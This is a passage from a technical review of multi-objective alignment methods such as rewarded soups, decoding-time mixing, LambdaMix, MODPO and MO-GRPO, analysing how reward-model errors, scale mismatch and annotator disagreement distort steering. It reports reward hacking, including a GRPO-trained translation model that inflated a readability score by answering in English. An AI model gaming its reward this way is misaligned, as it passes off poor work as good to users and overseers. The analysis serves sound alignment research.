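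## How steering methods turn weights into behaviour and pass on errors

The combined-score calculations assumed that training finds the best policy for each weighting separately. Most methods save computation by training only one or a few models and interpolating to get the other settings. A reward error can then affect a setting in ways that the combined-score formula does not include.

### One training run per weighting

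The most compute-intensive method trains a separate policy on $\hat r_w$ for each weighting on offer, starting from the reference policy each time. Errors enter each policy through the combined score, as before. During training, however, every reward model with a nonzero weight scores responses from the policy that will serve that weighting, a safeguard that some methods using less compute lack. If a balanced policy starts to exploit a flaw in the helpfulness model, the harmlessness model's scores may discourage those responses.

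A developer who varies the weights in steps of 0.1 needs 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three. A coarser grid is risky because a small change in preferences can require a very different policy, as Rame and colleagues note.

Fixed weights also cause problems within a training run. Lu and colleagues found that some objectives level off early but keep their full share of the updates. Their rewards were simple rules that a program can check. With a learned reward model, continuing to optimise an objective after it levels off could teach the policy to exploit the reward model's flaws. One of their remedies shifts weight during training to the objectives that can still improve, but the final policy then no longer corresponds to a weighting that anyone chose.

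### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups need only one run per objective. Each run starts from the same model and produces a specialist with parameters $\theta_i$, trained with all the weight on its own reward. The deployer's setting is a weighted average of the parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, show how this relates to training on the combined reward. Their method averages the specialists every $m$ steps and restarts them all from the average. Let $L_i$ be the loss for objective $i$ and $\eta$ the step size. If $m$ is 1, the average after a step is

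$$\sum_i w_i\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_i(\theta)\big) = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

which is exactly a step on the weighted loss. If $m$ is the length of the whole run, the method is a rewarded soup. The two procedures therefore begin identically and separate because each specialist in a soup goes on to learn from its own responses. A helpfulness specialist can spend most of its run exploiting a fault in the helpfulness model, and the harmlessness model never scores the result. Each specialist brings its own degree of overoptimization into the average, and no reward model scores the averaged policy's responses until someone tests it.

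The method depends on a hypothesis that Rame and colleagues call linear mode connectivity: on every reward $R_k$, the averaged model should score at least as high as the specialists do on average.

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If the specialists score 8 and 4 on helpfulness, an equal average of their weights should score at least 6. Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the hypothesis, and the soups came close to the policies trained separately for each weighting. On an area measure where lower is better, soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. But $R_k$ is a proxy reward here, so if an averaged model still exploits a flaw in it, the inflated score counts as support for the hypothesis.

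The inequality isn't guaranteed to hold. Shi and colleagues point out that two neural networks can have different parameters and behave the same. An attention layer, for example, uses two matrices $Q$ and $K$ only through their product, so flipping the sign of both doesn't change the layer's output. If one specialist has $(Q, K)$ and another has $(-Q, -K)$, averaging them equally makes both matrices zero and loses what both specialists learned. Specialists that start from the same pre-trained model are unlikely to end up with opposite signs, and Rame and colleagues rely on that shared start to keep their weights close together.

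Conflicting objectives can still make specialist models diverge. Ghari and colleagues warn that averaging them may then produce a model that does badly on every objective. For convex losses, which real language models don't have, they bound how far the merged policy falls short of the best one. One term in this bound grows with $(m-1)^2$, so merging more often reduces that term. They add that a tighter bound mainly reflects better progress in training and may bring more overfitting. This matters when rewards are faulty, because an algorithm that is better at optimising a proxy reward can also exploit its flaws more.

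### Whether averaging dilutes errors

Averaging can remove quirks specific to one model. WARM (2024) averages the parameters of several reward models for the same objective, and WARP (2024) averages policies that share a reward. In both cases, the models have in common what they learned correctly but may differ in their mistakes, so averaging should preserve what they learned correctly and reduce the mistakes.

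A rewarded soup, which averages the parameters of specialist models, combines errors differently. Suppose training a helpfulness specialist adds 1 to the log-odds of helpful responses and 1 to the log-odds of responses with some irrelevant feature, such as a cheerful opening. Averaging two such specialists that learned different irrelevant features keeps the increase for helpfulness at 1 and reduces the increase for each irrelevant feature to 0.5. Averaging one of them with a harmlessness specialist that learned neither change reduces both increases to 0.5, so the irrelevant feature is as strong relative to helpfulness as before. These figures assume that averaging parameters also averages the specialists' log-probabilities, which is approximately right when their parameters are close. Errors caused by a flaw in the reward model are harder to remove, since every specialist trained on that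 model may learn them.

Measurements by Rame and colleagues partly support dilution. The team trained image generators on two models of aesthetic taste, called ava and cafe. A soup with 10% or 20% of the cafe specialist scored higher on ava than the ava specialist did. This gain can't come from correcting ava's errors, because the score was measured with ava, so averaging more likely repaired a flaw in the ava specialist's training.

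In another experiment, they trained image-captioning models on two measures of overlap with human captions and tested the soups on other measures. The soups again scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores. But most of the test measures also count words shared with the same captions, so they are likely to share faults with the training measures. Averaging the specialists' predictions worked better still, but took twice as much computation to run. None of these tests used a gold reward model, so the claim that a soup dilutes reward-model errors remains an inference.

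### What Lemma 1 promises

Rame and colleagues also claim that soups reduce reward misspecification, the gap between the rewards used in training and what the user wants. Their Lemma 1 has two conditions. The soups must include a best policy for every trade-off between the proxy rewards, and the user's own reward must be a weighted sum of those proxies:

$$\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i, \qquad \hat\mu_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \hat\mu_i = 1$$

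If the soups form a complete Pareto front, some soup is optimal for $\hat R$. This follows almost directly from the definition of a Pareto front. For example, if a user weights one proxy at 70% and the other at 30%, the front contains the best policy for that weighting.

The lemma handles unknown weights but not faulty scores, because its second condition treats the proxies' errors as part of what the user wants. In the earlier Gaussian example with opposed length errors, no mixture of $r_1 + L$ and $r_2 - L$ can match the reward of a user who cares only about true helpfulness, $r_1$. Even the best setting leaves this user with less than a perfect reward model would allow. Mixing in the second proxy helps this user, who doesn't care about $r_2$, only because its error happens to cancel part of the length bonus.

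In the example where both reward models overrate length, a user who values both true rewards equally gains at most 0.32 on each, whatever the choice of $\lambda$ and even if the soups cover the proxy front completely. With perfect reward models, the same user could gain 0.71 on each.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that are linear in the proxies. They suggest training on a larger and more varied set of proxies so that mixtures cover more of what users want. This would help if the new reward models made different mistakes, but adding another model with the same length bias would leave the bonus for length in place.

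### Mixing predictions at decoding time

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their predictions as the model writes. At each step it picks the token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y_{<t}, s \mid x)^{w_i}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Choosing one token at a time only approximates the exact product over whole responses described earlier, because the token with the highest product now may lead to a worse sentence later.

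Shi and colleagues prove that when specialists fall short of the optimum, the loss in the combined objective is at most $2e^C\mathcal L$. Here $\mathcal L$ is the largest difference in log-probability between a specialist and the optimal policy for its reward, and $C$ limits how far these policies can be from the reference. Both the loss and the optimum are measured by the rewards used in training. A specialist that perfectly exploits a faulty reward model has $\mathcal L = 0$, so the bound can be zero for a policy that people would dislike.

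On a three-objective assistant task with equal weights, MOD achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging. It balanced harmlessness against humour less well than separate training did.

Another test used benchmarks in place of reward models and combined three models specialised in coding, safety and general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems, against 42% for the coding specialist alone. With nearly equal weights it solved 22%, less than the 26% solved by the weakest of the three models. A mixture can therefore do worse on a task than every model in it, even when no weighting was meant to sacrifice that task.

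MOD also accepts negative weights, as long as the total is one. Shi and colleagues kept increasing the weight on helpfulness and put a negative weight on harmlessness:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 |
| 2, −1 | 7.45 | −11.96 |
| 4, −3 | 8.68 | −13.78 |
| 5, −4 | 7.49 | −14.88 |

At the last setting, the helpfulness score falls even though its weight has risen. In the Gaussian model, with independent scores of equal variance, these weights make the KL divergence $5^2 + 4^2 = 41$ times that of a single specialist. The mixture's responses are probably unlike any the specialists produced in training. At the same weights, the model with averaged parameters only repeated a single word.

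### One policy that takes the weights as input

Conditional Language Policy (CLP, 2024) trains a single policy that receives the weights, either in its prompt or through a change in its parameters, and rewards it with the matching weighted sum. LambdaMix belongs to the same family. It keeps the base model's matrix $W_0$ fixed in each layer that it adapts and adds a small trainable matrix, called an adapter, for each objective:

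$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_t \lambda_t B_t A_t$$

$B_tA_t$ is the adapter for objective $t$, while $\alpha$ and $r$ are constants that set its scale and size. The same weights $\lambda$ mix the adapters and combine the rewards. Unlike a soup, LambdaMix learns from responses that mixed policies generated, so the reward models score these responses during training.

The drawback is that settings share parameters. An update at equal weights uses the combined score and changes both adapters, so a fault in the helpfulness model can alter the harmlessness adapter, which is the only adapter in use when harmlessness has all the weight. In the exact formula, a reward with zero weight has no influence, but here its errors can still affect the model's behaviour. Karouzos and Aletras didn't trace errors in this way, but their update rule implies that this can happen.

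Later training at the harmlessness end can undo some of this. LambdaMix cycles through four weightings: each end, the middle and one drawn at random. All four start at equal weights and spread out quickly, and by update 30 of 500 the weight at either end can already be 0.98. A setting of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore gets little direct training unless the random draw falls near it. Its behaviour depends mainly on how well the adapters interpolate.

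Karouzos and Aletras also tested versions of the method on Qwen3.5-9B in which they held the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both at one half during training. They then varied the mixture at test time in the usual way:

| Varied during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
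| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

With either one fixed, steering nearly disappears, and a deployer who changed the weights to avoid an error would get almost the same policy. Prompt conditioning, the CLP variant in the comparison, had ranges of only 0.30 and 0.38.

The bottom row also helps explain LambdaMix's high scores. Five specialists that standardised their rewards in the same way together reached a hypervolume of 0.7409. The version that varied nothing reached 0.8203, 60% of the way from the specialists to the full method. Much of the advantage therefore has little to do with steering. It may come from having two adapters instead of one, from how training initialises them, or from the policy optimising the reward models harder. The proxy scores can't show whether harder optimisation was an improvement.

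### Asking for a score

Rewards-in-Context (2024) lets a deployer request target reward scores instead of setting weights. In the supervised form of this idea, as Ghari and colleagues describe it, engineers append each response's reward scores to its prompt and train the model to produce that response. At deployment, the deployer writes the desired scores into the prompt, and the model should produce a response that would earn them.

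If the model learns this perfectly, it draws from the responses that have the requested proxy scores, including those that got their scores through an error. In the Gaussian example where both reward models overrate length and the true objectives conflict, asking for a score of 2 on each gives responses that average 0.4 on both true helpfulness and true harmlessness. The other 1.6 points of each score come from length.

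A deployer can also ask for scores that never occurred together. Requesting 6 and 6 in the same example would call for responses nearly five standard deviations longer than average, and the training data would contain almost none. The model then has to extrapolate from more ordinary requests. Shi and colleagues criticise all such methods, including those that put weights in the prompt, for relying on generalisation that isn't guaranteed. Target scores also have no natural upper limit, unlike weights, which stay between zero and one.

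### Multi-objective DPO

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) trains on comparisons for one objective and brings in the others as a correction. For two objectives, its formula follows from the best policy for the combined score, which satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = w\,\hat r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,\hat r_2(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\hat r_2$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that an annotator for the second objective picks $y_c$ over $y_r$:

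$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta\log(\pi_w/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - w\,\Delta\hat r_1}{1-w}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value for the chosen response minus the value for the rejected one. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. In the version Shi and colleagues tested, $\hat r_1$ is the implicit reward of a specialist for the first objective, so faults in that specialist directly affect the probabilities.

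Suppose the comparisons are about harmlessness and imply a one-point lead for the chosen response. The two responses are equally helpful, but the rejected one is longer and the helpfulness specialist scores it two points too high. At equal weights, the difference in $\beta\log(\pi_w/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ between the chosen and rejected responses settles at $0.5\times(-2) + 0.5\times 1 = -0.5$. Without the error, it would be $+0.5$. The policy therefore moves towards the response that annotators rejected as more harmful, even though every harmlessness label was correct.

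MODPO needs a new training run for each weighting. Shi and colleagues report that MODPO did slightly better than MOD on a safety task, but they consider the difference acceptable given MOD's convenience.

### Why the stated weight is not the one that takes effect

All these methods inherit the problem that reward models for different objectives share no common scale. The preference data contain no judgment that one point of helpfulness is worth one point of harmlessness.

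Suppose a helpfulness model's scores become twice as large, perhaps because new annotators agree more often, while the order of the responses stays the same. With stated weights of one half each, the combined score is

$$0.5\,(2r_1) + 0.5\,r_2 = 1.5\left(\tfrac23\,r_1 + \tfrac13\,r_2\right)$$

Doubling the helpfulness scores turns the deployer's 50/50 weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness into an effective 67/33. The weights now also sum to 1.5 instead of 1, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and lets the policy move further from the reference. Suppose one response originally scored 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and another scored 2 and 4. Before the doubling, the second response has the higher combined score, 3 against 2.5. Afterwards, the first has the higher score, 4.5 against 4.

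If one reward's scale is $a$ times the other's, its effective weight is $wa/(wa + 1 - w)$:

| Stated weight | Effective weight, twice the scale | Effective weight, five times the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If one reward has five times the scale of the other, raising its stated weight from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its effective weight by only about 0.15. Most of the change in effective weight happens at stated weights below 0.5, where a deployer who wants a balanced model might never look.

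Methods that combine specialists have the same problem even if the reward scales match. A specialist's log-probabilities shift by $r_i/\beta_i$, so MOD mixes the objectives in proportion to $w_i/\beta_i$. A helpfulness specialist with $\beta = 0.05$ and a harmlessness specialist with $\beta = 0.1$ again turn 50/50 into 67/33. With parameter averaging, the best averaging weights $\lambda$ may also differ from the stated weights $w$. Shi and colleagues warn that setting $\lambda = w$ can give poor results. Rame and colleagues found it close to optimal for captioning, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the task.

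### High-variance rewards crowd out the others

A reward doesn't need larger average scores to dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied what happens when GRPO adds several rewards with equal weight. GRPO takes each response's total reward, subtracts the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

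$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward.

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward within the group before summing the rewards. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant no longer changes the advantage.

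The first test was a choice among 50 options. Three rewards largely favoured the same options but had random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO learned from all three rewards, while GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy ones. The noisiest reward had the most influence because of its noise, and a reward model whose errors vary widely between responses can gain influence in the same way.

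In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared the trained model's translations with those of the original model.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese: accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
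| Japanese: readability score | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Japanese: wins according to the judge | 50% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese: accuracy score | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Chinese: difficulty score (lower is easier) | −2.44 | −2.98 | −2.55 |
| Chinese: wins according to the judge | 50% | 33.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese: outputs not in Chinese | 14.7% | 68.7% | 5.6% |

A model trained with GRPO raised its Japanese readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by writing no Japanese at all. In one example it returned simple English, which scored 0.99. The damage was worst with this base model. With two other base models, GRPO still improved translations over the untrained model, but by less than MO-GRPO did.

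Ichihara and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward's fault from that of its scale by adding a large penalty to the Chinese readability reward for any output in another language. The share of such outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's win rates became 71.5% and 74.0%. Correcting the reward shrank the gap in win rates between the methods from 38.5 points to 2.5. Standardising had reduced how heavily the policy exploited the fault without correcting the fault itself.

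Ichihara and colleagues also trained general assistants on two rewards, a learned preference reward and a reward for staying close to a reference length. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, which they consider the right outcome for two conflicting rewards. But they chose the length reward because this preference model tends to favour longer answers, so some of the conflict may come from that bias. Giving both rewards equal influence, as MO-GRPO does, then stalls training even if better answers of the same length were available.

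### What normalization gains and what it cannot repair

MO-GRPO gives all objectives equal weight. For steering, GDPO (2026) standardises each reward within the group, applies the chosen weights and then standardises the combined values across the batch. LambdaMix uses the same procedure. Karouzos and Aletras trained it with and without standardising the separate rewards, keeping the batch step in both versions. The table gives the hypervolumes:

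| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness: with, without | Mathematics and format: with, without | Rewriting: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625, 0.7030 | 0.5291, 0.5136 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7913, 0.7678 | 0.6558, 0.7372 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735, 0.8481 | 0.8099, 0.7587 | 0.3858, 0.4378 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547, 0.8271 | 0.8895, 0.8978 | 0.4464, 0.4552 |

In the rewriting task, a model must keep the wording of a comment while removing clues about its author. Standardising helped all four models with the learned rewards, which have no common scale. It gave mixed results on mathematics and did worse on rewriting, where both scores already lie between 0 and 1.

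A reversal occurs when an objective's average score drops from one setting to the next even though its weight has gone up. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness, with or without standardising. Prompt conditioning had three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness, and averaging two specialists had three and one. Few reversals mean that the proxy scores follow the weights, but true quality may not, as the Gaussian example with opposed length errors showed.

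A likely reason for the mixed results is that standardising changes the trade-off between objectives from prompt to prompt. If four of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, a right answer and a wrong one end up 1.87 standard deviations apart. If seven are right, they end up 2.83 apart. At the same stated weight, offsetting a mistake on the easier problem therefore takes about 50% more of the other objective.

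Standardising scores can make small differences very large. Suppose a harmlessness model scores eight answers to a question about the boiling point of water, giving four of them 10.01 and the other four 9.99. After standardising, the two groups are almost exactly as far apart as four safe answers that score 10 and four dangerous ones that score 0. The gap of 0.02 may be nothing but error, yet training treats it as a serious difference in safety.

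Engineers can avoid this by estimating each reward's average and spread once and keeping them fixed. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this approach with figures from an older translation dataset, it also prevented the hacking, but the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They caution that such figures differ between domains, which can make learning unstable.

Neither approach measures how much of a reward's spread is error. Suppose a helpfulness score has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, while the harmlessness score is perfect with a variance of 1. Standardising divides the helpfulness score by 2, so a deployer who sets both weights to one half gets coefficients of 0.25 on true helpfulness and 0.5 on true harmlessness, a 33/67 split. Using the unstandardised scores would restore the 50/50 split but let through twice as much of the error. To choose between these options,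 engineers have to know how reliable each reward model is. Ichihara and colleagues list unequal reliability among the cases where their equal weighting can be a problem.

Standardising a reward model's scores does not change how it ranks a group of responses. A reward model that ranks simple English above correct Japanese will still do so afterwards. If two reward models both favour longer responses, that bias remains in both sets of standardised scores and therefore in every mixture of them.

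## What separates a conflict of values from a fault of measurement

A front can still slope downward after engineers put the rewards on a common scale. The slope has at least five possible causes, and several can act on the same prompt.

In a value conflict, no response fully serves both objectives. Suppose a man asks how to track his ex-wife's phone without her noticing. Working instructions would help him and endanger her, and a safe answer doesn't give him what he asked for.

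Disagreement between people can produce the same slope even if nobody sees a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a patient asks for the survival rate of her cancer. Some people think a plain figure is both the most helpful answer and the least harmful, because false hope leads to bad decisions. Others think a gentle answer without figures is both more helpful and less harmful. If the helpfulness labels come mostly from people who favour the plain figure and the harmlessness labels mostly from people who favour the gentle answer, the two reward models will disagree.

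A trade-off between helpfulness and safety can also come from the model's limited ability. If someone asks whether she can take two medicines together, a pharmacist can give an answer that is both useful and safe. A small model that doesn't know how the drugs interact can only guess, which is risky, or send her to a doctor, which is less helpful.

Sometimes a model can write a good answer, but training doesn't make it common. Asked for a convincing phishing email, a model might, once in a thousand attempts, refuse and offer to help with staff training. A small KL budget may prevent training from making that answer the usual one, since even unrelated objectives compete for the budget. The training method can also be at fault. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* warns that training on a weighted loss may miss updates that would improve every objective. Suppose an update changes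 two parameters by $a$ and $b$, which raises helpfulness by $3a$ and harmlessness by $b-a$. At equal weights, the steepest update has $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, so helpfulness gains 3 and harmlessness loses 0.5. An update of the same size with $a=0.5$ and $b=1$ would raise helpfulness by 1.5 and harmlessness by 0.5.

*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with an AI agent that edits the training code of models such as image classifiers. When the agent saw measurements of two competing behaviours as well as the overall task score, the share of its edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%.

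In a measurement conflict, the scores disagree about a response even though the objectives agree. Vu and colleagues give an example in which models answered a question about Silk Road, an online black market that opened in 2011. One answer gave the right year and scored 20.8 for helpfulness and −9.6 for harmlessness. Another gave the wrong year and invented founders, and scored 15.2 and −7.4. The harmlessness model scored the false answer higher, although giving the correct launch date is hardly more harmful than giving a wrong one.

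### From sloping scores to conflicting values

People who infer a value conflict from a downward slope rely on four premises, and each of the other causes defeats one of them:

| Premise | Cause that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Each score rises and falls with the quality it stands for | Measurement conflict |
| The people whose judgments define the objectives share the same standards | Disagreement between people |
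| Training found the best policies this model could have become | Limit of the training method or KL budget |
| No other model or writer could give better responses | Limit of the model's ability |

If all four conditions hold, the slope must come from prompts on which no response fully serves both objectives. If any of them fails, there may still be a value conflict, but the slope is no longer good evidence for it.

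Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to some prompts. A half-point fall in average harmlessness could come from a ten-point fall on one prompt in twenty and no change on the others. The two scores must also come from the same prompts. If a test measures harmlessness on dangerous requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, a policy can do well on both by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the ordinary ones, so a trade-off between the two averages can't be a value conflict.

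The cause of a trade-off matters more to a developer than to a deployer who can't retrain the model. The deployer has the same options whether the limit comes from the model's ability or from a conflict between objectives. A developer has reason to build a better model if ability is the limit, and to decide which objective should give way if the objectives conflict.

### When scores agree because judges mix up the objectives

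Scores for two objectives can rise together even when the objectives conflict, because annotators may let one quality colour their judgment of another. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For example, someone who likes an answer's careful tone may also rate its instructions as more useful than they are.

Suppose a share $h$ of each true reward spills over into the other score:

$$\hat r_1 = r_1 + h\,r_2, \qquad \hat r_2 = r_2 + h\,r_1$$

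Suppose the true rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are Gaussian with unit variance and a correlation of −0.5, so the two goals really do conflict. A spillover of $h \approx 0.27$ brings the correlation between their scores to zero, and $h = 0.5$ raises it to +0.5.

With accurate scores, training for helpfulness alone at a KL divergence of 1 would raise true helpfulness by 1.41 and lower true harmlessness by 0.71. With the halo, the same training raises true helpfulness by only 1.22 and leaves true harmlessness unchanged, although the harmlessness score rises by 0.61.

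The reason is that the combined score is still a mixture of the two true rewards, but with different weights:

$$\hat r_w = \big[w + (1-w)h\big]\,r_1 + \big[(1-w) + wh\big]\,r_2$$

With all the weight on helpfulness and $h=0.5$, the effective weights are two thirds and one third, so the deployer can reach only the middle third of the range. This kind of halo does no damage at equal weights, where a shared preference for length did the most, but it cuts off the ends of the front. If both scores rise at every setting, the deployer has no reason to suspect that the ends are missing.

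Using different annotators for each objective would reduce the problem, but it would cost more because several people would have to read each pair instead of one.

### How common conflicting pairs are

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted the pairs in the preference datasets BeaverTails and HelpSteer on which objectives favour different responses. Vu and colleagues counted such pairs among those their own method chose for labelling. The last column gives the share of pairs that would conflict if each objective's preference were set by an independent fair coin toss, which for $K$ objectives is $1 - 2^{1-K}$.

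| Data | Objectives | Pairs in conflict | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (Li and colleagues) | 2 | 53.8% | 50% |
| HelpSteer (Li and colleagues) | 5 | 17.9% | 93.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Vu and colleagues) | 2 | 50–60% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback (Vu and colleagues) | 4 | 29–44% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer (Vu and colleagues) | 5 | 58–80% | 93.8% |

In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 53.8% of pairs, while two unrelated objectives would conflict on half. For Gaussian rewards, a rate of 53.8% corresponds to a correlation of only −0.12, though Li and colleagues read it as a sign of strong conflict.

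The two rates for HelpSteer differ so much partly because conflicts were counted differently. Vu and colleagues compare reward-model scores and count a pair as conflicting if any two score differences have opposite signs, however small. Their method also favours conflicting pairs. Two of HelpSteer's five objectives are also complexity and verbosity, which describe a response without making it better. If one answer is concise and correct and the other is rambling and wrong, the pair counts as a conflict between correctness and verbosity, although few users would find it hard to choose between them.

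### Removing or rewriting conflicting pairs

Some researchers treat these conflicting pairs as a defect in the data. Li and colleagues measured the damage by training models on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The front fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, averaging the parameters of DPO specialists gave a front close to the untrained model's scores. However, the datasets with fewer conflicts also gave a narrower range of behaviour across the weights.

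A simple weighted DPO loss shows why the range narrows. Let $m$ be the lead that the policy's implicit reward gives to response A over response B. If the helpfulness label favours A, the harmlessness label favours B and helpfulness has weight $w$, the loss for this pair is

$$-\,w\log\sigma(m) \;-\; (1-w)\log\sigma(-m)$$

When the two labels conflict, the loss is smallest at $\sigma(m) = w$, where $m$ is the policy's lead for A and $w$ is the weight on the label favouring A. At equal weights the policy learns to treat the responses as equally good, and at a weight of 0.8 it learns a lead of 1.39 for A. If both labels favour A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ at every weighting. The weights therefore affect this loss only through conflicting pairs, and a dataset without any would give the same policy at every setting. Specialist models trained separately on such a dataset would have identical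 labels, so averaging them would not make the result steerable either. Li and colleagues instead suggest that removing conflicts makes the data less varied.

Because the datasets were the same size, those with more conflicts also had fewer pairs on which the objectives agreed. The lower fronts may come as much from having fewer of those pairs as from having more conflicts.

Li and colleagues address this by generating a third response that is better than both originals. They train one specialist per objective, mix the specialists' predictions at several weightings to sample new responses, and have the mixed model criticise and revise them. They keep a revision only if it outscores both originals on every objective, then use it in training as the preferred response over each of them. On BeaverTails, this raised the helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average. Each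 successful revision is some evidence that the original pair didn't reflect a value conflict, since a better response existed. But Li and colleagues scored the revisions with the specialists' own implicit rewards, so some revisions may have scored well only by exploiting the specialists' faults.

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) keeps only pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one on every objective. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. A pair can fail even without a conflict between objectives, because both reward models may prefer the response that the annotator rejected.

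They started from a model trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Whole dataset | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Pairs that fail the test | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Pairs that pass | 91.0% | 43.4% |

These results come from separate judges, so they are better evidence than the scores of the models that did the filtering. Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because it left less data. Xu and colleagues then sampled eight new responses per prompt and built pairs that passed the test with a wide gap in scores. Training on both objectives at once with these pairs instead of the original data raised the harmless share from 56% to 96% and the helpfulness win rate from 71% to 77%.

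Better data improved both results, so a value conflict can't explain the original shortfall. AdvBench tests harmlessness with dangerous requests, while AlpacaEval tests helpfulness with general instructions, so a single model could in principle do well on both.

Keeping only the pairs on which reward models agree can amplify a bias the models share. Suppose two models each pick the longer response 60% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. Among the pairs on which they agree, the longer response wins 69% of the time ($0.36/0.52$). The filter discards many errors that only one model makes, so the errors that both make become a larger share of what remains. Choosing pairs with the widest gap in scores can add to this, because a large error also widens the gap.

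### Keeping the informative conflicts

Vu and colleagues think conflicting pairs can be worth keeping. Their method, OGC-DPO, selects which pairs to label and for which objective. It estimates the probability that each objective's annotator would prefer response A and compares it with the policy's own preference. The larger the gap, the more a label should change the policy. If the estimates are 80% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness, the policy must differ from at least one of them by 30 percentage points or more. On a pair without a conflict, both gaps can shrink to zero. The method therefore tends to select conflicting pairs, even though it has no explicit rule for finding them, unless it has already covered similar ones.

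To test the value of conflicting pairs, Vu and colleagues excluded them and spent the same labelling budget on other pairs. The average reward was lower in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for two of the models and small on the other datasets.

They also distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. The table shows four of their examples, with the first response's score minus the second's:

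| Request | Responses compared | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address; declines | +10.1 | −45.4 | Informative |
| Help with a phishing site | Declines and offers legitimate guidance; only declines | +16.9 | −6.2 | Informative |
| A senator's home address | Two refusals with the same ending | −0.3 | +2.7 | Uninformative |
| Using emotional manipulation | Two bare refusals | +2.0 | −2.6 | Uninformative |

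In the last row, one refusal describes emotional manipulation as damaging to relationships and the other describes it as harmful behaviour. This difference in wording involves no conflict of values. Yet the simulated annotators in these experiments pick responses using the Bradley-Terry formula, so they would label this pair as a conflict about 83% of the time.

A conflict can be informative without being a conflict of values. The senator's address is a clear example of a value conflict, but both responses about phishing refuse the dangerous request, and it is hard to see why an offer to help with a lawful website should lower the harmlessness score by six points. The policy may still learn something useful about helpfulness from this pair, even though the disagreement comes from a faulty harmlessness score.

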